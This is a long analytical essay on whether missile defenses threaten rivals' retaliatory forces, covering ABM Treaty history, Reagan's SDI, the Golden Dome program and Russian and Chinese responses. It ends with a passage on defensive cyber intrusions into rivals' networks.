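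A shelter program that saved 70 percent of the people who would otherwise die in a retaliatory strike would weaken the rival's deterrent about as much as interceptors that stopped 70 percent of the warheads. Shelters are the hardest case to accept as offensive, because a concrete room under an apartment block is even less of a weapon than a fort. Unlike interceptors, shelters save roughly the same share of people whichever side strikes first.

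### The same shield against an attack and against retaliation

A missile defense that is far too weak to stop a first strike may still stop retaliation. Suppose a state has 500 interceptors, each with an independent 70 percent chance of destroying its target, and its rival uses no decoys. If the rival strikes first with 1,000 warheads, the interceptors can engage half of them and destroy about 350. The remaining 650 or so get through, enough to ruin any country.

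Suppose the shield's owner strikes first and destroys all but 100 of the rival's warheads. The owner can then fire five interceptors at each remaining warhead. The chance that a warhead gets past all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, so the expected number that arrive is 100 × 0.0024 = 0.24. The shield would stop more than 99 percent of the retaliation, compared with 35 percent of an attack. The table shows how the result changes with the number of surviving warheads.

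| Warheads fired in retaliation | Interceptors per warhead | Warheads expected to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 150 |
| 400 | 1 or 2 | 99 |
| 250 | 2 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.24 |

Without the shield, all 100 of the rival's surviving warheads would have arrived. To restore that threat, the rival now needs about 400 warheads to survive. If only a tenth of its force survives a first strike, it has to expand from 1,000 warheads to 4,000. The shield's owner is then in more danger than before it bought the 500 interceptors, because a first strike by the rival would put 3,650 warheads past the shield, where it could once have landed only 1,000.

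Most of the factors this calculation omits would make the shield less effective. Interceptors that share radars and software can all fail together. If there is a one-in-ten chance of this, about ten of the 100 warheads get through on average instead of 0.24. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the interceptors face 1,000 objects, and 65 of the 100 warheads arrive. The rival could also attack the radars first, or concentrate on a few cities that only some of the interceptors can reach. Even if everything works, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one warhead arrives, and few leaders would risk losing a city at those odds.

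The most important assumption is that only 100 warheads survive. A rival with 500 warheads on submarines that nobody can find could expect 150 to get through, so it would have little to fear from this shield. But in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case." A rival that reasons this way will assume that the shield works well and that its own forces perform badly.

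### Kosygin and McNamara in 1967

In 1967 the American government argued that missile defenses were dangerous, and the Soviet government took offense at the argument. By 1983 the Soviet government was making that argument and the American government was rejecting it.

In late 1966, the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American one. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written at that time, McNamara opposed a system meant to protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He argued that the Soviet Union would have to respond by adding offensive weapons, so an attack would be no less likely and the damage no smaller "in any meaningful sense."

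The behavior of McNamara's own department supported this. The Moscow system was expected to have only about 100 launchers, and US intelligence thought it could not cope with a very heavy attack. The United States had nevertheless spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other ways of getting through Soviet defenses. McNamara was also preparing to put three separately aimed warheads on each new Minuteman missile. Defenses were one of several reasons the military wanted such warheads, which later made silos on both sides more vulnerable.

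British leaders raised missile defense with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London in February 1967. According to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said any child knew that offensive weapons were easier to buy, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way." He understood the view that defenses stimulate new offensive weapons, but he thought that nuclear war would no longer be possible if every country could perfect its defenses, and that money saved on defenses would go into more missiles.

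In June, President Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara explain the American view over lunch. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary that probably dates from 1968, shows that the two sides partly misunderstood each other. Kosygin believed that the Americans wanted to limit only defenses. McNamara answered that he wanted limits on both defenses and offensive weapons, but Kosygin remained shocked by his remark that offensive weapons were cheaper. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later said privately that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak before so many people, according to a record in the National Security Archive (1967).

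Kosygin had said in London that a country was concerned with defense if it built ABM systems but did not develop its offensive weapons. This was a reasonable test of intentions, but his own country would have failed it, since McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have between 800 and 1,100 intercontinental missiles by 1971. However, many of these missiles were too inaccurate to destroy American silos, so the Soviet Union was not close to having both a disarming strike and a shield, the combination that the arithmetic shows to be dangerous.

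### The treaty of 1972

Five years later, the Soviet government accepted most of McNamara's position. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972) banned nationwide missile defenses. It allowed each side one site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one around its silos in North Dakota.

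According to the treaty's preamble, limits on defenses would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and would make nuclear war less likely. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* explains that each country thus left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. In the example above, 100 interceptors would let through 30 of the 100 surviving warheads, even if every warhead fell within the defended area. The treaty therefore did not need to prevent all defense of cities, and the Moscow site protected one.

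Many of the treaty's terms were meant to keep permitted equipment from becoming a nationwide missile defense. In 1966, American intelligence analysts disagreed about whether a line of missile sites across the northwestern Soviet Union was meant to stop bombers, ballistic missiles or both. The treaty banned giving air-defense missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles, or testing them for that purpose. New warning radars had to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward so that they would contribute as little as possible to defending the interior, as the State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon. The two governments also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and agreed not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check on the other.

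The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is evidence that rivals can agree on which defenses threaten them and write the distinction into rules about range, location and number. The United States and the Soviet Union already had large offensive forces, which made agreement easier. The United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty would have prohibited Golden Dome, the nationwide shield the United States now plans.

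### Reagan's speech and Nitze's criteria

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." His program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them, much the same moral argument that Kosygin had made in London.

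Reagan also acknowledged the main objection, that defenses "paired with offensive systems" could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy." But in the same speech he promised to preserve the nuclear deterrent and modernize American forces. Although he later offered to share the technology, a Soviet planner would therefore have faced that pairing for years at least.

In *Star Wars* (1986), a published discussion, the defense analyst John Pike explained the danger of both sides adding imperfect defenses to their existing missiles. Whichever side strikes first can destroy many of the other's missiles, damage its defenses and intercept much of the retaliation. William Phillips doubted this and asked why the Soviet Union didn't strike at once, since the United States had no defense. Pike answered that the Soviet Union also lacked the defense it would need to block American retaliation.

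Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed conditions under which defenses would make both sides safer. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, he said that a defense had to be effective, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding defenses had to cost the United States less than adding offensive weapons cost the Soviet Union. If a defense could not survive an attack, each side would have a reason to strike first. If it was too expensive, the Soviet Union could overwhelm it by building more missiles, as McNamara had predicted.

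Reagan adopted the criteria as policy that May. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, said the criteria were meant to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had worked with Nitze, replied that they were meant to kill only an early and imprudent deployment. Both remarks appear in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. According to an internal memo published by the State Department, the criteria had "shielded us from criticism that SDI is destabilizing."

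The three tests were a weaker answer to that criticism than the memo suggests, because they address the offense-defense balance but not distinguishability. A shield that was effective, durable and cheap would pass all three, and it would also be the best kind for blocking retaliation. Even the cost test depends on who strikes first. If the owner wants five interceptors for every warhead, it has to buy five more each time the rival adds one, so an interceptor must cost less than a fifth as much as a warhead. But if the owner strikes first and destroys nine warheads in ten, the rival has to buy ten to gain one survivor. An interceptor then passes if it costs less than twice as much as a warhead, leaving aside the cost of destroying the other nine.

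Nitze's fuller answer was to reduce offensive weapons while the defenses went up. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the plan, in which a decade of radical reductions would lead to a transition toward non-nuclear defenses and eventually to the elimination of all nuclear arms. Kenneth Dam, the Deputy Secretary of State, worried that nobody had explained how to pursue SDI and deep cuts together. The Soviets were telling everyone that they would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead, a response McNamara had predicted in 1967.

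### Would two good shields be safer than none?

Charles Glaser argued in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984) that even if the transition succeeded and both sides had excellent defenses, they might be less safe than under mutual vulnerability. His main reason was that a world of good defenses would be less robust to changes in technology. If each side can deliver 1,000 warheads after any attack, a new technology that stops 100 of them changes nothing important. If both shields are perfect and one side finds a way to get 20 warheads through, it can destroy 20 cities and the other cannot retaliate. Each side would therefore have strong reasons to look for such a breakthrough and to fear that the other had already made one.

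Imperfect shields are also sensitive to small changes in interceptor reliability. In the earlier example, reducing each interceptor's chance of success from 70 to 50 percent raises the expected number of arriving warheads from 0.24 to about 3. Neither side could test its whole shield against a real attack, so neither could be sure which success rate was right.

Glaser also considered defenses good enough to prevent the destruction of a whole society but not the loss of many cities. He thought a country would then need to be able to do roughly as much damage to its rival as its rival could do to it. Shue (1985), in *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence*, asked why the amounts should be equal. Deterring a regime reckless enough to want to annihilate the United States might take a threat twice as large, while deterring a cautious one might take only half. This objection is fair, but it makes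 the world Glaser was warning about look worse, because countries would have to judge how much damage is enough to deter each rival. They don't need to know this exactly when both sides can destroy each other many times over.

Even if good defenses make war more likely, they are not necessarily worse than mutual vulnerability, because they could still reduce the average number of deaths by making war less deadly when deterrence fails. If the yearly chance of war were 0.1 percent without shields and 0.2 percent with them, but a war would kill 100 million people without shields and 10 million with them, the expected deaths would be 100,000 a year without shields and 20,000 with them. Nobody knows the real figures, and the advantage disappears if the rival responds to the shield by quadrupling its arsenal.

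### The case for protecting people

Supporters of missile defense argue above all that a government has a duty to protect its people, and that deliberately leaving them vulnerable to attack is hard to reconcile with that duty. In *Weapons and Hope* (1984), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued for a strategy he called "live and let live," under which a country would prefer protecting itself to destroying its enemy. He wanted to move away from nuclear weapons toward non-nuclear defenses, and he thought missile defense made sense as part of that change rather than as an addition to existing arsenals.

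The strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne placed more weight on the possibility that deterrence will fail, through accident, miscalculation or an opponent who does not reason as American theorists expect. A president without defenses would then have to choose between surrendering and retaliating, which could save nobody. They also doubted that a country can credibly threaten to fight for its allies if fighting would destroy it. Others argued that a shield need not be perfect. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Deploying SDI in the 1990's*, no Soviet leader would launch a first strike knowing that even limited defenses made success very unlikely. If an attacker aimed one accurate warhead at each of 1,000 silos, 500 interceptors would save about 350 missiles.

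The argument about silos is sound, but it supports short-range interceptors around missile fields, which arms controllers objected to least. The argument about allies is more troubling for a rival. In *Victory Is Possible* (1980), Gray and Payne had proposed combining strikes on Soviet forces with homeland defenses to hold American deaths to about 20 million. They said this would make American threats more credible, which they wanted in order to protect Western Europe. A Soviet reader would have seen a plan for a first strike backed by a shield, the combination Soviet forces had to guard against.

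The hardest argument for opponents of missile defense to answer is that it could work against attackers with few missiles. McNamara himself estimated that a limited system costing about $4 billion could keep American deaths from 75 Chinese missiles below two million, and perhaps prevent them altogether if China had no more than 25. Such a system could also stop a missile launched by accident, which no threat of retaliation can deter. In September 1967, McNamara explained why a $40 billion shield against the Soviet Union would be futile, then announced a "thin" one against China for $5 billion.

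A thin shield need not threaten a large nuclear power. With 100 interceptors of the kind in the example, a state could fire four at each of 25 incoming warheads and expect an average of 0.2 to get through. Against 500 warheads from Soviet submarines, it could expect the same interceptors to stop only 70. But a rival also has to consider that the shield may expand. Senator J. William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long" (Gwertzman, 1967, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*), and McNamara admitted that there would be strong pressure to expand it.

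China had no such margin. The Pentagon expected it to have 10 to 50 rudimentary intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s, and the system was meant to make them nearly useless. If China wanted those missiles only to deter an American attack, the thin defense threatened it just as the heavy one would have threatened the Soviet Union.

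## How Russia and China have read American missile defense

President Nixon turned the thin shield against China that McNamara had announced into a defense of missile silos, and the ABM Treaty then kept American defenses small for thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, saying it hindered the country's defense against terrorists and "rogue states". The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

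Russia's first reaction was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but told Russians that it did not threaten their security, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, and it kept the land-based missiles with more than one warhead that the 1993 treaty would have banned. The Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived.

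The United States put its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and by 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California. They have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If the United States fires four at each incoming warhead, 44 interceptors can engage eleven warheads. That would have made almost no difference to Russia, which had thousands of warheads in 2002. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and such a system could have engaged more than half of them even if China had fired first.

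### Equipment with a second use

American officials said these defenses were meant to stop missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia and China paid more attention to what the equipment could do, and three cases gave them reasons to doubt that it was purely defensive.

In February 2008 the US Navy fired an SM-3, a ship-based interceptor built to stop ballistic missiles, at a dead American spy satellite and destroyed it at an altitude of about 250 kilometers. The government said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. The Navy needed only a few weeks to modify its missiles and software for the shot. Interceptors of this kind collide with warheads in space, and a satellite is in some ways an easier target because it follows a predictable path. China had destroyed one of its own satellites at a much greater altitude a year earlier, but the American shot showed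 that a state buying missile interceptors also gets a weapon against low satellites, including some that a rival might use to watch for an attack.

The launchers in Romania and Poland are a less clear case. The Romanian site opened in 2016 and the Polish one in 2024, both to protect Europe against missiles from the Middle East. They fire SM-3s from a land version of the Mk 41, a launcher that American warships also use for Tomahawk cruise missiles. Moscow said that the sites could therefore attack Russia and that they violated the 1987 treaty banning ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Washington replied that they lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a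 Mk 41 on the ground in California. The test showed that the missing equipment could be added to a land-based launcher, although it did not show that the Romanian site could fire a Tomahawk as it stood. A Russian observer outside the site could not tell whether the United States had added the equipment there.

In 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy THAAD, a system that shoots down shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight, in South Korea. China objected to its radar. The interceptors could not have reached Chinese missiles bound for America, because those missiles would fly north over the Arctic. But Chinese analysts feared that the radar could observe them from the side early in flight and help American defenders tell warheads from decoys. The United States said it would run the radar in a short-range mode pointed at North Korea, but crews could switch it to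 a long-range mode within hours.

China punished South Korean companies and stopped group tours until the two governments settled the quarrel in late 2017. The United States already had two radars of the same type in Japan, so a third probably added little to what it could see. China may have objected mainly to South Korea's closer military ties with Washington and used the radar as a convenient complaint, though the complaint had some technical basis.

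### From Putin's new weapons to the end of New START

On March 1, 2018, Putin presented several new weapons to the Russian parliament as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Nobody had listened to Russia before, he said, so "listen to us now." The weapons included Sarmat, a heavy missile that could attack over the South Pole, a direction American radars did not cover, and Avangard, a glider that would separate from its rocket and maneuver through the upper atmosphere. Putin also described a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, later named Burevestnik and Poseidon.

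China has said less than Russia about American missile defense but has expanded its nuclear forces more. In 2021 American researchers studying satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos under construction in three fields in northern China. That summer China also tested a glider that traveled most of the way around the world before descending, a route that avoids defenses facing north. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020. In 2024 it estimated more than 600 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030.

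New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States each to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought its defeat in Ukraine, but he had promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep them for another year. He added that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the arrangement.

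### What Golden Dome is supposed to do

Trump had ordered those preparations on January 27, 2025, a week after returning to office. His executive order, *The Iron Dome for America*, changed the aim of American missile defense. Since 2002, the official policy had been to stay ahead of rogue states and to stop accidental or unauthorized launches. Trump asked for a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a group that includes Russia and China. The program took the name Golden Dome a few months later.

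The shield is meant to work in layers. Satellites would detect and track missiles. Interceptors in orbit would hit them in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines are burning. Interceptors on the surface would try to stop any that got through. Trump also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch and for non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers and lasers.

Two provisions of Trump's order matter especially to a rival. Trump asked for a list of places to protect in turn against a "countervalue" attack by nuclear adversaries, meaning an attack on cities and industry instead of military forces. Jervis classed defenses of cities as mainly offensive because they block retaliation, though they would also help against a small attack or an attempt at blackmail. Trump also promised to guarantee America's own second-strike capability, but made no similar commitment about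 any other country's.

Official accounts of the plan differ in scale. When Trump presented it in May 2025, he said it would stop missiles launched from the other side of the world or even from space, and would take three years and $175 billion. This September, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described a more modest first stage. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he gave priority to defending against attacks by rogue nations and "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage would connect existing systems by 2028, and a second would add new technologies by 2035. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years.

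The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, had to devise its own design for Golden Dome because the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. The design had one layer of interceptors in space and three on the surface, according to the summary reproduced in the Criminal Law Library Blog's *CBO*. In May the CBO estimated that this system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including just over $1 trillion for acquisition (DefenseScoop, 2026). More than 60 percent of the total would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Without them, the estimate falls to about $448 billion. The CBO concluded that a large Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm the system, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates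 $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*.

No constellation of orbiting interceptors exists. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the money already provided was under contract. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion of its 2027 funds through a one-time bill outside the normal budget. Senate appropriators called relying on one-time money a threat to the program and offered $9.4 billion through the normal budget instead. They said they support Golden Dome and asked for an independent estimate of its cost.

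### Why orbit and pre-launch attack are harder to read as defensive

The ABM Treaty separated tolerable defenses from threatening ones by their location, range and number. These tests don't work well for interceptors in orbit. A fixed site in Alaska can hit only missiles that pass within its range. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so a constellation meant to cover one country also covers every other place at the same latitude. North Korea lies between about 38 and 43 degrees north, and China's three new silo fields lie between about 40 and 43 degrees. Even if an American government built orbiting interceptors intended only for North Korean missiles, they would also pass over China's silos.

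The same motion makes the system very expensive, because at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away to reach a missile before its engines burn out. In the CBO's design, the United States needs 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile it can engage at once. If the cost rises in proportion, defending against each additional missile in a rival's salvo would cost the United States more than $70 billion over 20 years. That is far more than the rival would pay for the missile, so the layer fails Nitze's cost test.

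A rival may still worry about orbital interceptors that can stop only ten missiles, because they would hit each missile in its boost phase, before it released its warheads and decoys. If each missile carried ten warheads, interceptors on the ground would have to find and hit 100 warheads among the decoys, while those in orbit would need only ten hits. Adding warheads to existing missiles, usually the cheapest way to overwhelm a shield, would not help against the orbital interceptors. The rival would have to build more missiles, launch them closer together, use weapons that fly differently or attack the satellites.

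In a crisis, a rival would be tempted to attack the satellites because their orbits are predictable. Destroying the few interceptors due to pass over its silos could open a gap in the defense for a few minutes. The rival would have to attack just before launching its missiles, so the United States might take the attack as the start of a nuclear war. Orbiting interceptors could also hit satellites, as the SM-3 did in 2008, and they would already be in space. Each side would then have weapons near the other's satellites and a reason to use them first.

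The order to defeat missiles before launch is harder still to reconcile with a purely defensive aim. An American president may intend to destroy a missile only when an enemy is about to fire it, but destroying it when no launch is imminent requires the same sensors and weapons. The analyst Todd Harrison told DefenseScoop that a planned "custody layer" of satellites, which would continuously track enemy missiles, would help with attacks before launch as well as with interception. These satellites could also threaten truck-mounted missiles, which survive by moving and hiding.

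| | Fixed ground sites | Interceptors in orbit | Attack before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles within reach | Those that pass near the site | Those launched at latitudes the orbits cover | Those the owner can find |
| What a rival can count | Silos and radars in known places | Satellites, though their purpose may be unclear | Very little, since many ordinary weapons would do |
| Other uses | Hitting low satellites | Hitting satellites | A disarming first strike |

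Jervis classifies nuclear forces by their effect on retaliation, which makes the last column easy to classify. A state can say that it would attack missiles only to forestall a launch, but its rival could not confirm this by inspection.

### The Russian and Chinese reading

The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), signed in Moscow on May 8 and published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and said the program rejected the link between offensive and defensive arms. Russia and China objected to its orbiting weapons and to its encouragement of attacks on missiles before launch. Their main fear, similar to McNamara's argument, was that the United States would call a first strike preventive, then use its defenses to stop a "radically weakened retaliatory strike".

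The two governments had complained about American defenses before, but only briefly in their 2019 statement. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, notes that the new text was much longer and more specific. In Beijing in May 2026, they called Golden Dome an "obvious threat to strategic stability", PBS reported. They also said that Washington had been irresponsible not to work on a replacement for New START, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

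On November 19, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. They committed to "upholding strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the declaration quoted in Sputnik's *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes the agreement as covering UN reform, refined fuel, less interference from international courts and the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war, a list that does not include missile defense. Trump could commit to strategic stability because the phrase does not specify whether missile defense strengthens or weakens it.

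### Reacting to a shield that may never work

In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that Golden Dome will probably be both ineffective and dangerous. They see no prospect of an effective defense against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. They say rivals will respond anyway, because rivals have to consider what the shield might do later as well as what it can do now. The program's budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and its order to stop missiles from any adversary give rivals enough reason to respond. Lamb and Grego expect more missiles and warheads, weapons that fly around or under the defenses, and attacks on the system in space or through computer networks. They also think a boost-phase defense would make crises faster and more automated, since a person or a machine would have to decide to fire within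 minutes of a launch.

The argument is stronger because weapons take so long to build. A missile that Russia starts designing now might enter service in the mid-2030s and stay there for 30 years. Its designers need to know what American defenses will look like in 2060, and they can learn little about that from the current test record. They do know what the American president has asked for. The secrecy that frustrated the CBO makes this worse, because rivals that cannot see the design have to plan against the system he ordered.

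The history of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) supports the argument in part. The Soviet Union studied many countermeasures but never carried out the huge build-up it had threatened. It did begin work on a maneuvering glider called Albatross, which the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig has identified as the ancestor of Avangard. Although SDI was never built, it thus helped produce a weapon that Russia deployed three decades later. But Soviet leaders also found that they could wait, and a rival today could watch the flight tests before spending much.

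American ambition cannot fully explain these reactions, though. The United States said repeatedly that the sites in Romania and Poland were not directed at Russia, but Russia treated them as a threat anyway. If rivals believe only the alarming statements, a future American government could not reassure them just by scaling back the program's stated goals.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters of Golden Dome answer that the United States tried restraint and it did not work. Trump argues in his order that the threat from advanced weapons grew over 40 years, even though American policy after 2002 was only to defend against rogue states and accidents. Russia and China developed new missiles and built their own air and missile defenses. On this account, the United States may as well protect itself, because Russia and China will build what they want either way.

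Russia's behavior gives this some support. It kept the missile-defense system around Moscow that the ABM Treaty allowed, and its newest mobile system, the S-500, is designed to stop intermediate-range missiles. China has tested an interceptor against a target of similar range. However, Liang points out that neither country has announced plans to defend its whole territory, so their systems do not endanger American retaliation the way Golden Dome is supposed to endanger theirs.

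Supporters can also argue that much of the shield is unrelated to retaliation. An enemy could fire a few conventional cruise missiles at American ports or airfields to keep the United States out of a distant war. Tom Karako, an analyst who favors stronger defenses, told DefenseScoop that the project had to start with air and cruise missile defense. These defenses should alarm a nuclear rival least, since Russia and China rely mainly on ballistic missiles to retaliate. Guetlein's first stage is similarly limited. If the United States stopped there, the Russian and Chinese complaint would be much weaker.

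The claim about restraint is weaker. The order dates the growth of the threat from the 1980s, but the ABM Treaty was in force for about half of those 40 years, and American and Russian arsenals were shrinking for much of that time. Most of the weapons that worry American planners appeared after the United States withdrew from the treaty. This timing is consistent with both the supporters' view that rivals build regardless and the critics' view that they build in response.

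### Did the defenses cause the build-ups?

Russian and Chinese statements about their motives cannot settle whether American missile defense caused their build-ups, because both governments have an interest in blaming Washington for weapons they may have wanted anyway. Putin said in 2001 that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not threaten Russia, but in 2018 he said it had forced him to respond. Better evidence comes from the timing of the build-ups, the kinds of weapons bought and the behavior of other countries.

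Britain is a useful comparison because it had no wish to blame the United States. In the 1970s it had a small force of submarine missiles, and the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 interceptors around Moscow. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a program to get its warheads past those interceptors, even though many experts thought the Soviet defense would not work well. Chevaline replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and other equipment. When Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021, the defense secretary, Ben Wallace, cited Russian investment in missile defense.

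Russia has also responded more by changing the types of weapons it builds than by building more of them. Its deployed strategic warheads fell from around 5,000 in 2002 to the New START limit in 2018. A shortage of money and the retirement of old Soviet missiles explain much of the decline, and Russia might have cut further if the ABM Treaty had survived. But Russia is unlikely to have agreed to any limits if it thought 44 interceptors endangered its deterrent. Even after Trump ordered a nationwide shield, Putin offered to keep the limits. In May 2026 China endorsed Russia's proposal to freeze forces at New START levels, according to the Polish research center OSW.

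The new Russian weapons are harder to explain without American missile defenses. An ordinary missile can deliver a warhead to an undefended city faster and more cheaply than a nuclear-powered torpedo or cruise missile can, so states buy these weapons mainly to get around defenses. This explanation is weaker for Sarmat, which was due to replace an aging heavy missile built in Soviet Ukraine and would have been needed in some form anyway. The weapons also gave design bureaus work and gave Putin something to boast about in a speech two and a half weeks before a presidential election.

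Whether American missile defense caused a build-up is a more pressing question for China than for Russia, because China's arsenal has grown more. If China wanted to be able to land 20 warheads on American cities after a first strike destroyed nine tenths of its force, it would need 200 warheads in the absence of a shield. If the 44 American interceptors could stop eleven of the surviving warheads, 31 would have to survive, and China would need 310. The shield would therefore add 110 warheads to the requirement, and the threat of a first strike would account for most of the other 200.

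| Size of Chinese force | Survivors (10%) | Survivors the shield would have to stop | Interceptors needed at four per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 310 | 31 | 11 | 44 |
| 600 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 320 |

On these assumptions, existing American defenses cannot explain the 600 warheads China had by 2024, let alone the 1,000 it may have by 2030. Missile defense could explain the buildup only if China was preparing for a much larger shield, which is possible. In January 2019, when the Pentagon published a review of missile defense, Trump said the goal was to destroy any missile launched at the United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". The written policy was more cautious, but construction of the silos began soon afterward, too early for Golden Dome to have caused it.

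China could also have other reasons for expanding its arsenal. If it thought an American first strike would destroy 95 percent of its force instead of 90, it would need 620 warheads to land 20 past the existing shield. Small changes in this estimate, which depends on American offensive forces, matter more than the interceptors do. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan found in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023) that Chinese strategists worry about missile defense together with precise conventional weapons and the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons in a limited war. Building hundreds of silos is a sensible response to the danger of a first strike, since an attacker must hit each one, but it is a less direct response to a shield than decoys or gliders.

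Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, emphasizes politics over military calculation, arguing that Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a way to make Washington accept China's rise. China's diplomacy is consistent with a concern for relative size. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) notes that China has refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. If the main motive is political, canceling Golden Dome would not stop the build-up.

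The Russian and Chinese statement of May 2025 objected not only to missile defense but also to American intermediate-range missiles near the two countries' borders, conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces, and military alliances. These complaints weaken the claim that defenses alone drive the build-ups, but they do not make defenses harmless. In the Chinese example, China needs ten more warheads for each one the shield can stop, because only a tenth of its force would survive a first strike. If nine tenths survived, it would need only about one more. The effect of a shield on a rival's arsenal therefore depends heavily on how much of that arsenal the shield's owner can destroy in a first strike.

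## Cyber defense that works inside other states' networks

A missile interceptor can operate from a state's own territory, but a government can often defend its computer networks better by first breaking into its rival's. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find such intrusions prudent. Each may then discover the other inside its systems and prepare for the worst.

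### Why a defender breaks in

Buchanan's argument starts with what defenders need to know. Nearly all the traffic on a large network is harmless, and intruders try to make theirs look harmless too. Defenders can block the servers an intruder uses if they know which ones they are, search for the malicious code if they have a copy, and ask the manufacturer to fix a software flaw if they know the intruder plans to use it.

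The attacker's own computers are the best place to learn these things. Buchanan uses documents leaked by Edward Snowden to describe an operation by the US National Security Agency (NSA) against Chinese military hackers. The NSA's intrusion unit first got into the machines the hackers routed their traffic through, then into five of the computers they worked from. It found the source code of their tools and information on their future targets, including White House officials and employees of defense contractors. The NSA fed intelligence of this kind into an automated system that by 2011 was blocking 28 major categories of threat. The agency also stopped Chinese hackers from breaking into the computers of four senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

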